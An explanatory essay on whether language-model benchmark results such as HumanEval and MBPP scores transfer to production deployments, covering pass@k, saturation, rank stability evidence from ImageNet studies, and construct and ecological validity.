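# Whether benchmark results for language models transfer to production deployments

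## What benchmarks and production deployments are, and what it means for a result to transfer

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply, such as an answer, a summary or code. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which developers use to compare two models, or one model before and after a change. A production deployment is a model in live use inside a product or workflow, together with the instructions, tools, software and users around it. Companies use benchmark results to choose models for deployments and to decide how to prompt them. Whether that is wise depends on whether the results transfer, meaning that a finding made in one setting also holds in another.

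### HumanEval and MBPP

Two programming benchmarks from the summer of 2021 come up constantly in this debate, partly because a computer can mark them without human judgement. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval and Codex, a model that OpenAI trained on public GitHub code. HumanEval has 164 Python problems. Each gives the model a function signature (the line that names the function and its inputs) and a docstring (a comment that describes what the function should do, often with worked examples), and the model has to write the rest. An average of 7.7 unit tests per problem then run the code and check its outputs. The researchers wrote every problem by hand because Codex had already trained on much of GitHub, where solutions to well-known exercises are easy to find.

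The usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes its tests, averaged over the problems. Chen and colleagues estimated it by drawing n attempts per problem (they used 200), counting the number c that passed, and computing

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that k attempts picked at random from the n all fail. With k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the plain pass rate. If 50 of 200 attempts pass, pass@1 is 25% and pass@10 is about 95%.

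So the choice of k already involves an assumption about use, since a correct answer somewhere among a hundred attempts helps only a user who can pick it out. One version of Codex produced at least one correct answer in 100 attempts on 77.5% of the problems. When Chen and colleagues picked the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, without looking at the tests, the figure was 44.5%. They pointed out that an autocomplete tool is in just this position, because its user has no unit tests to choose with. (The main Codex model scored 28.8% at pass@1, and its predecessor GPT-3 scored 0%. GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant, ran on a distinct production version of Codex, so the tested model and the deployed one differed from the start.)

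A team at Google released MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) a month later, in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021). Crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of Python wrote its 974 short tasks, each with a plain-language description (usually a single sentence), a reference solution and three test cases. The median solution is five lines long. Every MBPP prompt contains the three tests that will be used to mark the answer, whereas the worked examples in HumanEval's prompts vary in number and format. The team's largest model solved 59.6% of the problems when given 80 attempts at each.

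Some of the crowdworkers' tasks were vague or oddly constructed, so Austin and colleagues edited a subset by hand. On the same 100 problems, their model's score rose from 63% with the original versions to 79% with the edited ones. The edits changed the wording, the function signatures and how well the descriptions matched the tests, so much of the 16-point gain came from how the tasks were specified.

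Both benchmarks are now largely solved. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, showing each one its error messages and giving it up to four chances to repair its code. The best scores were 96.3% on HumanEval and 93.8% on a cleaned-up MBPP subset of 257 problems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses HumanEval as an example of saturation, which means that the leading models score so close together, and so near the maximum, that nobody can reliably tell them apart. The paper found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. It does not treat saturation as a fault in itself, since a valid test that every leading model passes is evidence that the task is solved. But a saturated benchmark provides no reliable ranking of the leading models that could transfer to production. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems,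 the difference between 93% and 96% is about five problems.

Researchers still use HumanEval and MBPP to test whether a technique helps, often on small or unusual models that have plenty of room to improve. In October 2026, *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, versions with more rigorous test cases, on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, whose scores ranged from 34.1% to 78.0%. A month earlier, *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026) reported 7.07% on HumanEval for a new kind of model that writes its whole answer in one step. Johnson (2026), in *The Perplexity Paradox*, used both benchmarks to study how far one can shorten a prompt before the generated code stops working.

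Readers comparing such papers have to check which MBPP problems and tests each one used. The diffusion study used 500 problems for MBPP and 378 for MBPP+, but it ran only the basic tests on the 378, not the stronger tests that the plus sign refers to. Arimbur's 257 problems are a third selection.

### One benchmark item and one production instruction

`incr_list` is one of the easier problems in HumanEval. The prompt gives the signature of a function that takes a list of numbers, a one-sentence description of its output (the same list with each element increased by 1), and two worked examples. A correct answer takes one line. Chen and colleagues estimated that a single attempt by their 12-billion-parameter Codex would pass with probability 0.9.

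Compare an invented instruction of the kind that an automated software pipeline might send to a model:

> Role: maintainer of the billing service.
> Task ID: BILL-2291-c. Attempt 3 of 4.
> Using the schema from the output of BILL-2291-a, change the invoice export so that refunds appear as negative lines. Attempt 2 failed the type check (log attached). Keep all public function names. Return a patch only.

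The `incr_list` prompt contains everything a programmer needs. The billing task depends on a schema that an earlier task produced, and if the harness (the software that supplies the model's prompts and tools and runs its actions) fails to fetch that schema, even an excellent model can only guess. The retry count means that two attempts have already failed, which might reasonably make a model change its approach, and HumanEval has nothing comparable. The task ID has no bearing on the code, but the model still processes it as part of the prompt. It takes experiments to establish whether such text affects the output, and surveys of real prompts to establish how common it is.

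HumanEval grades code with tests written before any model saw the problem. In the deployment, a reviewer may accept the patch, send it back, or accept it and find out a month later that the refunds were wrong. The outcome measure is the result the company cares about, such as patches merged and not later reverted, and a HumanEval score is at best a stand-in for it.

### Four kinds of finding

Transfer has to be judged for each particular finding, because the question of whether HumanEval transfers is too vague to answer. It helps to distinguish an absolute score (model A solves 92% of tasks), a ranking (A beats B), the direction of an effect (shortening the prompt hurts performance) and a threshold, which is a cut-off value used to make a decision (keep at least 60% of the prompt).

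Suppose a team tests three models with the whole prompt and with two shortened versions, first on a benchmark and then in its own deployment. For each model, the team uses the shortest prompt that keeps at least 95% of the model's whole-prompt score. All the numbers are invented.

| Tasks passed (%) | Whole prompt | 80% of prompt kept | 60% of prompt kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, benchmark | 92 | 91 | 90 |
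| Model B, benchmark | 85 | 84 | 83 |
| Model C, benchmark | 74 | 73 | 72 |
| Model A, deployment | 61 | 59 | 44 |
| Model B, deployment | 52 | 50 | 37 |
| Model C, deployment | 40 | 38 | 26 |

The ranking transfers, because A beats B and B beats C in every column of both settings. The direction also transfers, because shorter prompts do worse everywhere. The scores and the threshold do not. Scores on the whole prompt are 31 to 34 points lower in the deployment, and under the rule the team could cut the prompt to 60% on the benchmark but only to 80% in the deployment. A team that picked model A from the benchmark would have picked correctly, but if it had also used the benchmark's 60% cut-off, it would have lost more than a quarter of A's successes.

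A ranking compares models under one condition, while this threshold compares conditions within one model. A ranking transfers if the models stay in the same order, even if their scores fall or move closer together, but the threshold transfers only if scores start to drop at the same prompt length. Evidence that either result transfers is therefore weak evidence that the other does. For example, a deployment could reverse the order of models A and B without changing the safe prompt length.

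Akhtar and colleagues' measurements of saturation show the same split when the formula changes rather than the setting. Their index divides the gap between the first and fifth models on a benchmark by the gap's standard error to get R, then computes exp(−R²), so values near 1 mean the gap is small compared with the noise. They call a benchmark highly saturated from 0.7 upward. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, they calculate the standard error with the square root of the number of test items rather than the number itself. When they used the full number, the order of the 60 benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 means identical order), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, though most moved only to a neighbouring one. The order of their list is therefore more trustworthy than the count of 29.

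In Arimbur's results, all seven models scored 6.7 to 22.8 points lower on MBPP than on HumanEval on the first attempt, so the scores did not transfer between the tests. A chance to repair the code helped every model on both tests, so the direction of that effect did transfer. The size of the effect differed, with gains of 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP.

Arimbur describes the ranking of models as largely consistent across HumanEval and MBPP. That is fair for the final scores, where the same two models lead and the same two come last. The ranking is less consistent on first attempts, where Gemini 2.5 Flash came third on HumanEval and sixth on MBPP. Some of the inconsistency has little to do with programming skill. Gemini 2.5 Pro started low on HumanEval partly because its written-out reasoning sometimes interfered with the software that extracted the code from its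 answers. The two benchmarks are also much more similar to each other than either is to a billing pipeline, since both consist of short Python functions with unit tests.

### Construct, external, predictive and ecological validity

Psychologists have debated for decades when a test result means anything outside the test, and benchmark researchers have borrowed their terms. Construct validity is whether a test measures the quality its makers or users claim it measures. HumanEval is presented as a test only of writing correct functions from docstrings, so treating its score as a measure of general programming ability requires further argument. External validity is whether a conclusion holds for participants, tasks and situations other than those studied. Predictive validity is how well a score predicts a later outcome, usually expressed as a correlation or an error. Ecological validity is how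 well behaviour in a test represents or predicts behaviour in the setting of use.

A benchmark can have one kind of validity and lack another. If a company deploys a dozen models and finds that their HumanEval scores correlate strongly with the share of their patches that reviewers merge, HumanEval has high predictive validity for that company. This is true even if its engineers don't spend their days on docstring exercises and nobody knows exactly which ability the test measures. A test built from the company's own old tickets looks exactly like the work, but if every candidate model scores between 95% and 97%, its scores are little help in predicting which will do better. A finding from HumanEval that also holds on MBPP has gained some external validity, but it may still not hold on the company's billing pipeline.

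Researchers disagree about how these terms relate. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) treats construct validity as the overarching concept and ecological and predictive validity as aspects of it. In *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020) treat ecological validity as a special case of external validity, the case where findings generalize to naturally occurring situations. Machine-learning researchers have also started to use "external validity" for what the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl called concurrent validity, according to *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026). Concurrent validity means that two independently built tests of the same ability give strongly correlated scores, so a benchmark could have external validity in this sense even if no one had compared its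 results with a deployment.

### Brunswik's term and what became of it

The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term "ecological validity," which originally meant the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and a property of an object in the world, such as the size of an image on the retina and the distance of the object that cast it. The higher the correlation, the more useful the cue is to an animal or person trying to get around. Ecological validity in this sense was a number that described an environment, not an experiment.

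Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, trace how later psychologists attached the term to a different complaint, that laboratory experiments are too artificial and too simple to reveal how people behave in daily life. They find the term applied to stimuli, tasks, settings, results, theories and data, often without a definition, and they object that critics use it as "a blunt weapon" to dismiss experiments. The definitions that do exist conflict. Urie Bronfenbrenner, for instance, defined it by whether the participants' environment had the properties the investigator supposed it had. On that view, a strange laboratory room is a good place to study how children react to a strange room but a poor place to study how they behave at home.

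Much the same complaint applies to language models. Every benchmark differs from every deployment in some respect, so saying that a benchmark lacks ecological validity is uninformative unless the speaker names the deployment and the difference that matters. Brunswik's idea of representative design helps here. Later writers have confused it with ecological validity, a mistake that Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) also set out to correct in *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience*. Representative design requires researchers to specify the conditions to which they want to generalize, then sample tasks and situations from those conditions as they would sample people from a population. For the billing pipeline, that would mean drawing test items from its own past instructions, including metadata and failed attempts.

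de Vries and colleagues worked out something similar for language interfaces a year before HumanEval appeared. Their ideal procedure starts by finding people who would benefit from a language interface for some task. Researchers then record those people at the task while a hidden human plays the part of the machine, train a model on the recordings, and ask the same kind of people how satisfied they are with it. Benchmarks depart from this in five common ways: synthetic language, artificial tasks, participants who are not prospective users, scripts or priming, and interfaces limited to a single turn.

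De Vries and colleagues' example of the wrong participants is a data set of questions about photographs. The task was partly motivated by helping blind people, but the questions came from sighted crowdworkers told to stump a smart robot. HumanEval and MBPP share at least two of the five departures, since researchers and crowdworkers made up the tasks and the model normally gets one turn. De Vries and colleagues accept artificial tasks as a good playground for new ideas about learning and modelling, but they object to using them for incremental research, where it is unclear whether a small improvement will ever carry over to an application. That distinction fits the two coding benchmarks fairly well, since a large effect on them is worth following up but a gain of a point or two is hard to interpret.

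The most practical scheme for describing where a test and its target differ comes from the psychologist Mark Schmuckler, who in 2001 separated the nature of the stimuli, the task or response, and the research context. Holleman and colleagues question how researchers usually apply it, which is to rate each dimension from artificial to natural and from simple to complex and then combine the ratings into an overall verdict, but the scheme is useful without these ratings. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to language models as content (what goes into the model), task (what the model has to do) and context (the technical and interactive environment in which the model works).

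Content, task and context all change between `incr_list` and the billing instruction. The content goes from a self-contained docstring to a ticket with references and metadata, the task from writing a function to patching an existing system, and the context from a bare prompt to a pipeline with tools, logs and a retry limit. If a model does worse on the billing work, that result alone doesn't show which change was responsible. Wang and colleagues note that recent benchmarks have improved on content and task by using real user queries and scenarios closer to actual work, but that context has had less attention. They use the term context validity for whether a measurement made in one evaluation environment holds in another. Context is also fairly easy to test by itself, because an experimenter can keep the items and the task fixed and change only the access surface (the route to the model)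 from a programming interface (API) to a chat product.

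## The case that benchmark rankings carry over

People with the most optimistic view of transfer accept that a model's score of 85% on one benchmark is a poor guide to its score anywhere else. But they think the ranking of models is much more stable than the scores, and stable enough to guide choices between models and to explain how machine learning progressed with such crude tests.

### Hardt's argument

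Computer scientist Moritz Hardt makes this case in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He agrees with critics that benchmarks narrow research goals, encourage gaming and favor models that exploit quirks in the data, and that results fail to transfer to the real world for many reasons. Benchmarks also shouldn't have worked in theory. Statisticians advise locking a test set away, because people who keep tuning against the same questions end up fitting those questions. Machine-learning researchers instead put their test sets online and competed on them for years.

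Yet ImageNet, a benchmark for recognizing objects in photographs, reliably supported better models for nearly a decade. Hardt's explanation is that the scores themselves were never what mattered. To decide whether a new design is worth adopting, researchers need to know only whether it beats the old one, and that comparison kept coming out the same way on other data. Rankings, he writes, are "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". (*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) works out formally what such inferences have to assume.)

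The same reasoning should help a company choose between two models, but it doesn't help the company decide whether the better one is good enough to deploy, since that depends on the score.

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes Hardt as believing that today's benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. He claims that benchmarks worked in the past for a reason, and that researchers can recover what made them work.

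### The evidence from ImageNet

Three studies of image recognition provide the historical evidence. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set from new photographs. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested thousands of models on many kinds of unfamiliar images. In *ImageNot* (2024), Salaudeen and Hardt built a dataset meant to resemble ImageNet only in size.

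| Study | Held fixed | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Recht and colleagues | The trained models, the classes, the source of the photographs and the labelling procedure | The photographs |
| Miller and colleagues | The task and the training data within each comparison | The test images (new sources, places, years or distortions), as well as the type of model and how long it trained |
| Salaudeen and Hardt | Nine model designs, the number of classes and the number of images per class | The classes, the source, the labelling method and the training data |

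In the first study, every model did worse on the new photographs. The drop was 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet, equal to about five years of progress in the field. The best model on the old test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line predicted the new accuracy from the old one:

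$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

The slope is important for Hardt's argument. Each extra point on the old test was worth 1.11 points on the new one, so the newest models generally lost slightly less than older ones. They should have lost the most if years of tuning had fitted the models to the old photographs, since they came out of the most tuning. Sampling error can't explain the drop either, because with 10,000 photographs it is about one point either way. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and they recovered the old scores almost exactly by using only the easiest images from their candidate pool. This kind of extra difficulty lowers every model's score by a similar amount, so it leaves the order mostly intact.

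Miller and colleagues studied how common such straight lines are. They trained more than 3,000 models and tested each one on familiar and unfamiliar images. A line explained 99.6% of the variation in the suitably rescaled scores on unfamiliar images for the rebuilt ImageNet test, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, it explained 88.1% among models first trained on ImageNet, but only 53.6% among models trained from scratch.

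The pattern did not hold for breast-tissue slides, where models had to detect tumours in samples from a hospital absent from the training data. Models that scored 95% on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from the new one. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and imaged the tissue. This comparison is among the closest to a real deployment, and a ranking from the training hospitals would have been nearly useless for choosing between good models.

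ImageNot is the most extreme test of the three. Salaudeen and Hardt chose 1,000 nouns outside ImageNet's classes and picked 1,000 web images for each by comparing captions with the noun's dictionary definition, without checking the labels. They then trained nine well-known designs from scratch, from AlexNet to much more recent networks, and gave each the same tuning budget so that they could not steer the results towards the order they expected. Accuracy ranged from roughly 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in exactly the same order. Each design's relative improvement over AlexNet was also about the same on both datasets (a correlation of 0.99).

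Salaudeen and Hardt restrict their claim to benchmarks as a tool for scientific progress, so it would be a mistake to read this as a result about choosing products. The nine designs were milestones from about a decade of research, and Salaudeen and Hardt retrained every one on the new data. A company choosing between finished language models can't do that, and each model comes with whatever training its developer gave it.

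### Common factors in language-model scores

For language models, the most favourable evidence is that scores on very different benchmarks rise and fall together. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected the scores that developers and testers had published for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covered only 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They asked whether these scores could predict the missing ones.

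Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two factors describe most of their table of benchmark scores. The first is general capability, to which all 133 benchmarks contribute in the same direction, and it orders the models much as their average scores do. The second separates long-document and coding tasks (MBPP+ is among the benchmarks furthest to this side) from competition mathematics and web search by agents. Earlier researchers had found similar patterns. One analysis that Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite covered 591 models and attributed 85% of the variation to a single factor.

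Their prediction method, BenchPress, first puts percentage scores on a scale that spreads out values near 0 and 100, and standardizes each benchmark. It then predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \bar{x} + (\bar{x}_{m} - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x}_{b} - \bar{x}) + \mathbf{u}_m \cdot \mathbf{v}_b$$

The first term is the overall average, and the next two adjust for how strong the model is and how high scores on the benchmark tend to be. The last term multiplies two numbers for the model by two for the benchmark to capture whether the model does unusually well or badly on this type of task. A final step converts the result back into an ordinary score.

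BenchPress predicted the rest of a model's published scores from its results on five benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, HLE, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1), with a median error of 3.93 points. This figure somewhat understates the error, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos selected the five benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the error, and they counted the five known scores as predictions with zero error. In a stricter test on 27 newer models, they trained BenchPress only on models released before the one being predicted. Given five randomly chosen scores, it had a median error of 4.83 points, again with the known scores counted as having zero error.

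They also checked whether the predictions put models in the right order. They hid half of each model's known scores, predicted them with BenchPress, and compared pairs of models on the same benchmark. When the true scores were at least two points apart, the predicted order was correct for 88.0% of pairs, well above the 50% expected from guessing. But half of each model's scores were visible in this test, so it doesn't show how well BenchPress would order models using scores from only five benchmarks.

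Benchmarks can share strong common factors and still often disagree about which of two similar models is better. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks disagreed on about 24% of pairs on average. Agreement was little higher between benchmarks of the same skill, averaging 0.55 for the two mathematics tests. Zhang (2026) points out that the model you would ship after looking at one popular benchmark might not be the one you would pick from another.

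Hardt accepts that the stability of the ImageNet era does not extend to leaderboards that combine many tasks, where adding a weak model can change the order of the leaders. For single tasks, he and his colleagues blame the instability on unequal preparation, which Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. A model trained on a lot of material resembling the test scores higher than an equally good model trained without it, so a weaker model can outrank a stronger one. This is not cheating, since the developer need not have used the test questions themselves.

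To correct for unequal preparation, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each of the 61 models on the same training examples for a benchmark before testing it, and repeated this for all 24 benchmarks. Average agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks ranked about 88% of model pairs in the same order on average, up from about 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and for the two mathematics tests it rose from 0.55 to 0.84. This is good evidence that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement, at least among models of up to 14 billion parameters, the largest they tested.

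The procedure needs training data, which many newer benchmarks lack, and access to fine-tuning, which some commercial providers restrict. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) instead adapts the models through reinforcement learning at test time, which removes the need for training data and yields similar gains in agreement.

A more basic limit is that the remedy ranks models by what they could do after adaptation. A company that plans to fine-tune needs that ranking, but one that will use a model as it comes is still choosing under the conditions that produced 0.52. Zhang and colleagues say that ordinary testing remains useful for judging whether a model is ready to deploy, although they point out that companies often adapt models to some degree.

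### Agreement among benchmarks and agreement with deployment

None of the language-model evidence so far ranks models by their results in a live product. BenchPress predicts one published score from others. The general factor behind those scores may well be an ability that also helps in production, but it could partly reflect features the tests share, such as clear instructions and answers that are easy to mark. The direct check is to rank the same models on a benchmark and on outcomes from live use, as researchers have begun to do for automated code reviewers.

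In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) partly tested whether benchmark rankings carry over for commonsense reasoning. They ranked 23 open models, from six families and with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, on four popular commonsense benchmarks and on revised versions of them. They then ranked the models on eight downstream tasks that should call on the same knowledge, such as recognizing sarcasm, working out what a speaker is implying, or tracking what someone falsely believes.

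Models typically moved six to seven places between a benchmark and a downstream task. If two rankings of 23 models were unrelated, models would move about 7.7 places on average, so the benchmarks were only modestly better than no information. The top three on a benchmark and the top three on a task usually had about one model in common. Results varied widely between tasks. WinoGrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous word refers to, ranked models in almost the same order as the false-belief task (a rank correlation of 0.88), while some benchmarks partly reversed the ranking on implied meaning. Matching a benchmark to a task by topic did not help.

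This result is weaker evidence about deployment than it first appears. The downstream tasks are also short multiple-choice tests, and some are very small. One has 31 items, so if a model gets half of them right, its score has a standard error of about 9 points, which is enough to move the model several places in the ranking by luck. The models date from 2022 to 2024, and Gevers and Daelemans scored them by the probability each model assigned to each answer instead of by the text it wrote. The study does undermine the assumption that a ranking on a test of "commonsense" will hold for any task that needs common sense.

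*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) compared models on a library cataloguing task, sorting documents by subject, first on a benchmark of machine-written documents and then on passages from real books and real catalogue records. The models' rankings transferred more reliably than their scores, as Hardt would predict. But Bommarito warns that the scores do not estimate accuracy on a library's production data. He also cites a study of financial text in which a model's general rank did not reliably predict its rank on finance tasks.

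In one small business test, the setup with the strongest model performed worst. Rui Yang Teo (2026), writing for the World Economic Forum in *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice*, describes a system of AI agents that resolves errors in supplier invoices, built with a large company and tested on 44 invoices. The premium setup, which used the strongest reasoning model available, resolved 91% without human help, while a budget setup resolved 95% and a mid-priced one resolved all 44. Every failure came from the check for duplicate invoices, where the strongest model gave equivocal answers on borderline cases that a simpler model flagged.

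First and last place differ by four invoices. If those two setups were equally good, the premium one would still have all four failures about one time in sixteen. The setups also used different models to read the documents, and the expected order came from price and reputation rather than a particular benchmark. The result is a reason to test before buying the top model, but it is weak evidence that rankings generally reverse in production.

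### Wide gaps and narrow gaps

Defenders of rankings can reply, with support from the evidence, that most of these reversals involve models that were close to begin with. BenchPress correctly ordered 83.8% of all untied pairs, 88.0% of pairs with a true gap of at least two points, and 92.1% of pairs with a true gap of at least five. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, the first-place model fell to third and the fourth-place model rose to first, but both scored 72.2%. AlexNet, far down the list, stayed in 64th place.

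The larger a model's benchmark lead, the more likely it is to also lead in deployment. Suppose that deployment scores follow benchmark scores on average, but each model's score also shifts by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 4 points (an invented figure). The gap between two models' scores then shifts with a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. A model that leads by 2 points on the benchmark would also lead in deployment about 64% of the time, rising to 81% for a 5-point lead and over 99% for a 15-point lead.

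Benchmark rankings are most useful for drawing up a shortlist. A company can probably rule out a model that trails by 15 points on a relevant benchmark, but a 2-point lead at the top should count for less than a modest difference in price. Rankings help least in choosing between leading models with similar scores, which is often the final choice a company has to make.

The reply also depends on the random shifts being small compared with the gaps, and the benchmark doesn't show how large the shifts will be. The commonsense study included models of 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, a range that should have made the order fairly easy to preserve, but models still moved a long way in the rankings. On the tissue slides, models tied at 95% were as much as 45 points apart at the new hospital. The choice between two models can therefore matter even when they are nearly tied on a benchmark.

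## The case that benchmarks measure the wrong thing for deployment

Critics argue that a benchmark score supports a claim about a quality, such as programming ability, only if the tasks represent that quality. Many benchmarks neither define the quality nor sample it carefully, so their scores are poor evidence of how a model will perform in use. Even two benchmarks that rank models identically can both measure something other than what a deployment needs. Such complaints are common, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) gathered about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 on the limitations of benchmarking.

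### Constructs and the tasks that stand in for them

The idea that tasks must represent a quality comes from the social sciences, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argued that computer scientists should adopt it. Social scientists use the term "construct" for a quality that nobody can observe directly, like teacher effectiveness. To measure a construct, they have to choose something observable, such as pupils' test scores, and assume a relationship between the two.

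More data doesn't repair a bad assumption. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate measurement error with a person's height h, where the nth measurement is

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

If measurement errors average out to zero, as they roughly do with a ruler, the mean of many measurements approaches the true height. But people on dating sites tend to overstate their height, so the average of a thousand reports would be precise but too high. Similarly, adding more docstring problems to HumanEval would reduce its sampling error without making it a better test of how well a model can maintain a billing system.

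Their most serious example comes from US health care, where some providers use models to find the patients with the greatest needs for programs that offer extra care. Many of these models predict future costs rather than needs. Black patients tended to have lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, partly because they had less access to care. Such a model can therefore predict costs accurately and still pick the wrong patients. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black.

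Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects and treat each as a matter of degree. Two of these are content validity, which is how fully a measure covers the construct and how well it excludes everything else, and convergent validity, which is how well it agrees with other measures of the same construct. They warn that agreement with unvalidated measures can be falsely reassuring. For instance, tools that predict reoffending will agree with each other if they all count arrests as crimes. Correlations between benchmarks as similar as HumanEval and MBPP may mislead for the same reason.

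*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to benchmarks treated as tests of general ability. It examines how the developers of GLUE and ImageNet chose what to include. GLUE's creators, who wanted to test "general language understanding", informally asked colleagues to suggest tasks, received 30 suggestions, and narrowed them down largely for practical reasons such as licensing and awkward formats. Every remaining task involved classifying a sentence or a pair of sentences. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words built for another purpose. About 45% of its images came from the United States, compared with roughly 1% each from China and India.

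Raji and colleagues accept that such benchmarks are useful for well-defined tasks. They object to treating the scores as measures of general progress, and especially to marketing that presents them as evidence that a product will work. They also quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but anyone planning to eat a wild mushroom would want at least 99%. So even when a score measures the right thing, a company can't use it to judge whether a model is good enough without knowing how serious the model's errors would be.

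### A review of 445 benchmark articles

Raji and colleagues examined only two benchmarks closely. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 articles to find out how common these weaknesses are among language model benchmarks. A keyword search of titles and abstracts narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, to 2,189, and a language model (GPT-4o mini) narrowed those to 522. Reviewers read the 522 and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and reported how language models performed on it. They answered 21 questions about each article, covering the definition of the quality being measured, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

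| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the quality it measures | 78.2% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Takes at least some items from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Compares its results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Samples at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
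| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Definitions were more common than the critics' argument might suggest, but reviewers judged 47.8% of them contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning.

The findings on realism bear most directly on deployment. An example of a complete real-world task is writing a database query from a plain-language request and a description of the database. About a third of the benchmarks (32.3%) used partly real tasks, such as carrying out real people's shopping requests on a mock website, and 36.9% used representative ones, such as exam-style science questions. Another 40.7% used tasks constructed for the test, and 28.5% used nothing else. (The categories overlap.)

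Reusing existing material as a benchmark can distort scores in ways that are easy to miss. AIME, a mathematics exam that many developers use as a benchmark, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how well it handles larger numbers, which would matter a lot in an accounting product. The paper also finds that GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, is generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics but more doubtful as evidence of general logical reasoning.

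Scoring needs validation too. Language models graded at least some of the answers in 17.1% of the benchmarks, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to models used as graders.

The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences. More importantly for transfer, the reviewers coded how benchmarks were designed and reported but didn't check any scores against deployments, so a badly documented benchmark could still predict deployment performance well. The review is good evidence that designers often fail to show that their benchmarks are valid, but it doesn't establish how many are invalid.

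### Separating ability from model size

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to measure construct validity from the scores themselves. If mathematical ability is distinct, scores on mathematics tests should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on history trivia. If all tests correlate equally with each other, there is little reason to believe in a separate mathematical ability. Kearns looked for these patterns in the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes logic puzzles, sarcasm detection and counting objects.

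The usual method is factor analysis, which treats a model's scores as the product of a few hidden capabilities plus error:

$$\mathbf{b} = \mathbf{L}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{e}$$

Here **b** lists the model's scores, **f** its level on each capability, **L** how strongly each capability affects each task, and **e** the errors. The trouble is that larger models do better on almost everything, so the method can mistake size for an ability. Kearns therefore made each capability depend on the number of parameters n:

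$$\mathbf{f} = \mathbf{w}\log n + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

The vector **w** is how much each capability grows with size, and **ε** is the remainder that size doesn't explain. Kearns also transformed the scores so that accuracy rises along an S-shaped curve, starting at the level of random guessing.

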